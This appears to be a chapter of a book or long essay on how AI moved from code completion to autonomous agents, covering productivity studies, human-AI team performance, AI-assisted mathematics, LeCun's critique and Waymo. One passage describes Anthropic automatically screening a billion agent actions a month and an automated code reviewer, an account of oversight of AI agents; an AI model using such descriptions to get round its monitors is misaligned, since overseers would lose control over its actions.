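Tests show what a system can do when an examiner sets the task. Use at work gives a different kind of evidence, because people have to decide how much of a job to hand over and how much of the result to check. Programmers have handed over more of their work than any other group.

### From code completion to agents

GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI released as a preview in 2021, was the first widely used AI tool for programmers. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) had programmers write a small web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it.

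After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, programmers could describe a problem and get a whole function back. They still had to copy it into their own files, run it, and paste any error messages into the chat. An agent edits the files, runs the program, reads the errors and tries again on its own.

Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Before then, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work for hours by themselves.

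Early agents didn't always save time. METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This misjudgment is a reason to be careful with a March 2026 Anthropic poll, in which the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

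The models have improved a great deal since the METR experiment. On the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

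### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) pointed out that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. Anthropic had reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. It's hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as productive in a single quarter. They may have started generating much more code of little value, or the two figures may measure different things.

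AI can write 90% of the code without making engineers ten times as fast. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the productivity gain at that share is probably less than twofold, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. Engineers also do other work. If writing code took up 40% of an engineer's week and AI reduced that to nothing, the engineer would get through work 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

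Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, the scale used for the estimate comes from Epoch AI, and Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured. Anthropic's own models rated the work, just as a Claude model judged whether the programming sessions succeeded. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes letting outside evaluators verify such figures.

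METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research and development, using internal performance data, staffing records, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, the pace without that help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

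The estimate is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, so AI assistance remains a quite plausible cause.

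### What people still do

In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded somewhat more often, though the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. People therefore seem to contribute their understanding of what the program is for more than their programming skill.

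People at Anthropic also review the work, but not all of it. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action they take, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Software must do nearly all of the screening, because 5,000 people sharing a billion decisions would each have 200,000 to check in a month.

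An automated reviewer also checks each proposed code change before Anthropic merges it. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Engineers still set goals and can intervene, but they no longer watch each step the way a Copilot user did in 2021. MYCIN's designers expected a physician to consider each recommendation, and by that standard these systems have not been assistants for some time.

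### Users outside the AI companies

Others have moved in the same direction, but not as far. In February 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that people used Claude more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper. Seven months later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, which often meant handing over the whole task.

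These two reports don't establish a trend, because the first mostly concerns people typing into a chat window and the second concerns businesses that build Claude into their software. Data from the chat service alone give a better comparison. Anthropic's September 2025 report found that users delegated a complete task in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reported that by August 2026, people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations. That study used a different definition, so the figures don't form a single series. In June, Anthropic (2026) said that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI.

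Many people who use assistants have not moved on to agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code.

Some of this caution is reasonable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Such models can still be very useful as assistants, but an employer can't leave them to do the job unsupervised.

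### Whether people improve on the machine

Vinge hoped that people and computers would do better together than either could alone, and chess was the first real test of his idea. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers prevented the tactical mistakes that Kasparov usually exploited. In 2005 two amateurs running three computers won an open tournament for human-computer teams, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at choosing which program to consult about which position.

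That was roughly the high point for human-machine teams. Within a few years, as Gwern Branwen describes, human mistakes were increasingly deciding such games. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, top-level games now nearly always end in draws. So the teams had an advantage over computers alone for only about a decade.

A little algebra shows why such an advantage tends to disappear. Suppose a machine is right with probability a. A person checks its answers, corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and mistakenly overrules a share w of the right ones. The team is then right with probability

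a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The team is right more often than the machine alone only if w, the share of the machine's right answers that the person spoils, is less than c(1 − a)/a, where a is the machine's accuracy and c is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects. Suppose the person corrects half of the mistakes. If the machine is right 60% of the time, the person must spoil less than a third of its right answers for the team to do better. The limit falls to 5.6% when the machine is right 90% of the time, and to 0.5% at 99%. So as the machine improves, a person whose skill hasn't changed can go from raising its accuracy to lowering it.

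*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. For example, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered performance. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached only 69%.

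The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between given options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, showed signs of a gain, but few of the experiments covered them. These results are dated, since most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's. However, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh and colleagues (2024), found a similar problem with GPT-4. Physicians who could use it had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those with their usual references, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

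More recently, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its research sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best April model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, because it chose moments when the person had gone wrong. The experiment therefore estimates how often the model would correct a person's mistakes, but not how often it would spoil good decisions.

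Vinge also suggested pairing human intuition with computers for "hillclimbing", which means improving a solution through repeated small changes. Computers turned out to be able to do this with very little human help. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026.

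None of this means that intelligence amplification failed. The people in these experiments generally did better with AI than without it, and Vinge's singularity needed only people who could outperform any unaided human. But he also thought amplification would be an easier route than AI, and in these fields experts often began to hinder the machine soon after it became good enough to help them.

### Research in mathematics

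Mathematical research is the strongest case of AI doing work that nobody knew how to do. A proof may require ideas that don't exist yet. AI systems contributed to two major results in November 2026, with a different division of labour in each.

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also used. Reading it at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed within the week.

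Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song contributed less to the ideas behind their result. They posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. It runs in linear time, or time proportional to the number of links, so no method can be faster by more than a constant factor. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had achieved this in 1995 with a method that makes random choices. Without randomness, the best proven bound had been Bernard Chazelle's from 2000, which exceeded linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly.

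In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, though nobody knew how fast that was. The new result implies that their method runs in linear time, so the practical gain is small. But leading computer scientists had failed to solve the problem for decades.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that symbolic mathematics programs relieved people of low-level drudgery. In a later paper, by contrast, Khanna and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas, which they then verified, simplified and clarified. Scott Aaronson, who discussed the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), says using AI this way has become standard in theoretical computer science.

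These results make it very hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. But mathematics is unusually suitable for autonomous work because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever produced it. A Lean proof checker doesn't overrule correct steps, so the problem that ruined the chess teams hardly arises. Both mathematical problems were also already famous. Neither result shows that a model can tell which unsolved problems are worth years of effort, or invent a new field, as Goertzel means when he says that people keep creating new tasks.

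In AI research, a high score is a weaker check than a mathematical proof, because the method that earned it may work only in the setting where it was tested. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed all the experiments. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

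### LeCun's objection from cars and household robots

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks success with symbols has misled people about how close machines are to general intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asks how an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, when driving systems remain far less reliable after enormous numbers of examples and simulated trials. He answers that people and animals have already learned how the world works, mostly by watching it. Their "world models" let them predict what an action will do without trying it, so a new driver already knows that driving off a cliff is a bad idea.

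LeCun extended the argument to housework in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without special training, he said, but nobody has a robot that can. He also compared the data that children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives perhaps 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes in total. A large language model of that time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much, though a person would need some 170,000 years to read it. LeCun concludes that most of what we know doesn't come from language, and that models trained on text will never acquire it.

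LeCun objects to a method, but he expects machines to surpass people eventually. He has a stake in the matter, since he left Meta to start a company that develops world models.

Later evidence counts against his remark about reliability on the road. By the end of 2025, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving in the same areas and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The cars still couldn't drive everywhere a person can. They operated only in areas that Waymo had prepared for, and staff could advise a car that got stuck.

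LeCun's point about efficiency holds up better. Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, plus billions in simulation. At 25 miles an hour, the road miles alone amount to 800,000 hours, or 40,000 times the teenager's 20 hours. This inefficiency is a bigger problem for AGI than for a company like Waymo, whose cars can all use what one of them learns. A machine that needs so much practice for each new skill will struggle with a task that nobody has prepared it for.

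Household robots lagged far behind the cars, and a test of one illustrates LeCun's point well. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried it for *The Wall Street Journal*, a person in a virtual reality headset controlled it throughout, and it took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher.

Research robots gave more reason for optimism. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it made mistakes with things like unfamiliar drawer handles. It had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, plus much more data from other robots and the web. The 400 hours are far closer to the teenager's 20 than to Waymo's total, probably for the reason LeCun gives, since the broad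 training had already taught the model something about homes and objects. This result also weakens his conclusion, because part of that knowledge came from the kind of model he considers a dead end.

An AI system that can prove theorems but can't load a dishwasher is extremely capable, yet it falls short of AGI if AGI includes physical tasks. Many definitions leave them out. For those that include them, the evidence from 2025 supports a delay more than a permanent barrier, since AI systems were getting better at both driving and housework with methods that LeCun had expected to fall short.

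### What the companies intended

Assistance tools turned into systems that work largely alone, at least in programming. This doesn't show that limited AI becomes general on its own, because the companies developing these tools were already aiming at more advanced AI. OpenAI was founded to build AGI six years before it helped to create Copilot. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Claude Code was partly a step in that plan. The history of these companies therefore can't show how much of the change came from the technology's own momentum and how much from what its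 makers were trying to do.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so customers' payments seem to have covered most of what it had spent. Many of those customers only wanted help with a program or a report, but they helped to fund a company that intends to build AGI. This creates a kind of momentum toward AGI, though it depends on the seller's ambitions, and a company with other aims would use the money differently.

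Waymo comes closer to a test of limited AI developed for a single purpose. It worked on driving for more than fifteen years, with ample money and strong competitors. Its system replaced the driver but still did nothing except drive. Waymo has also used Google's general-purpose models in its research, so the narrow system gained breadth from general ones. Spreadsheets and satellite navigation similarly became more automatic over decades of work, but they did not become more general until their makers added language models that other people had built.
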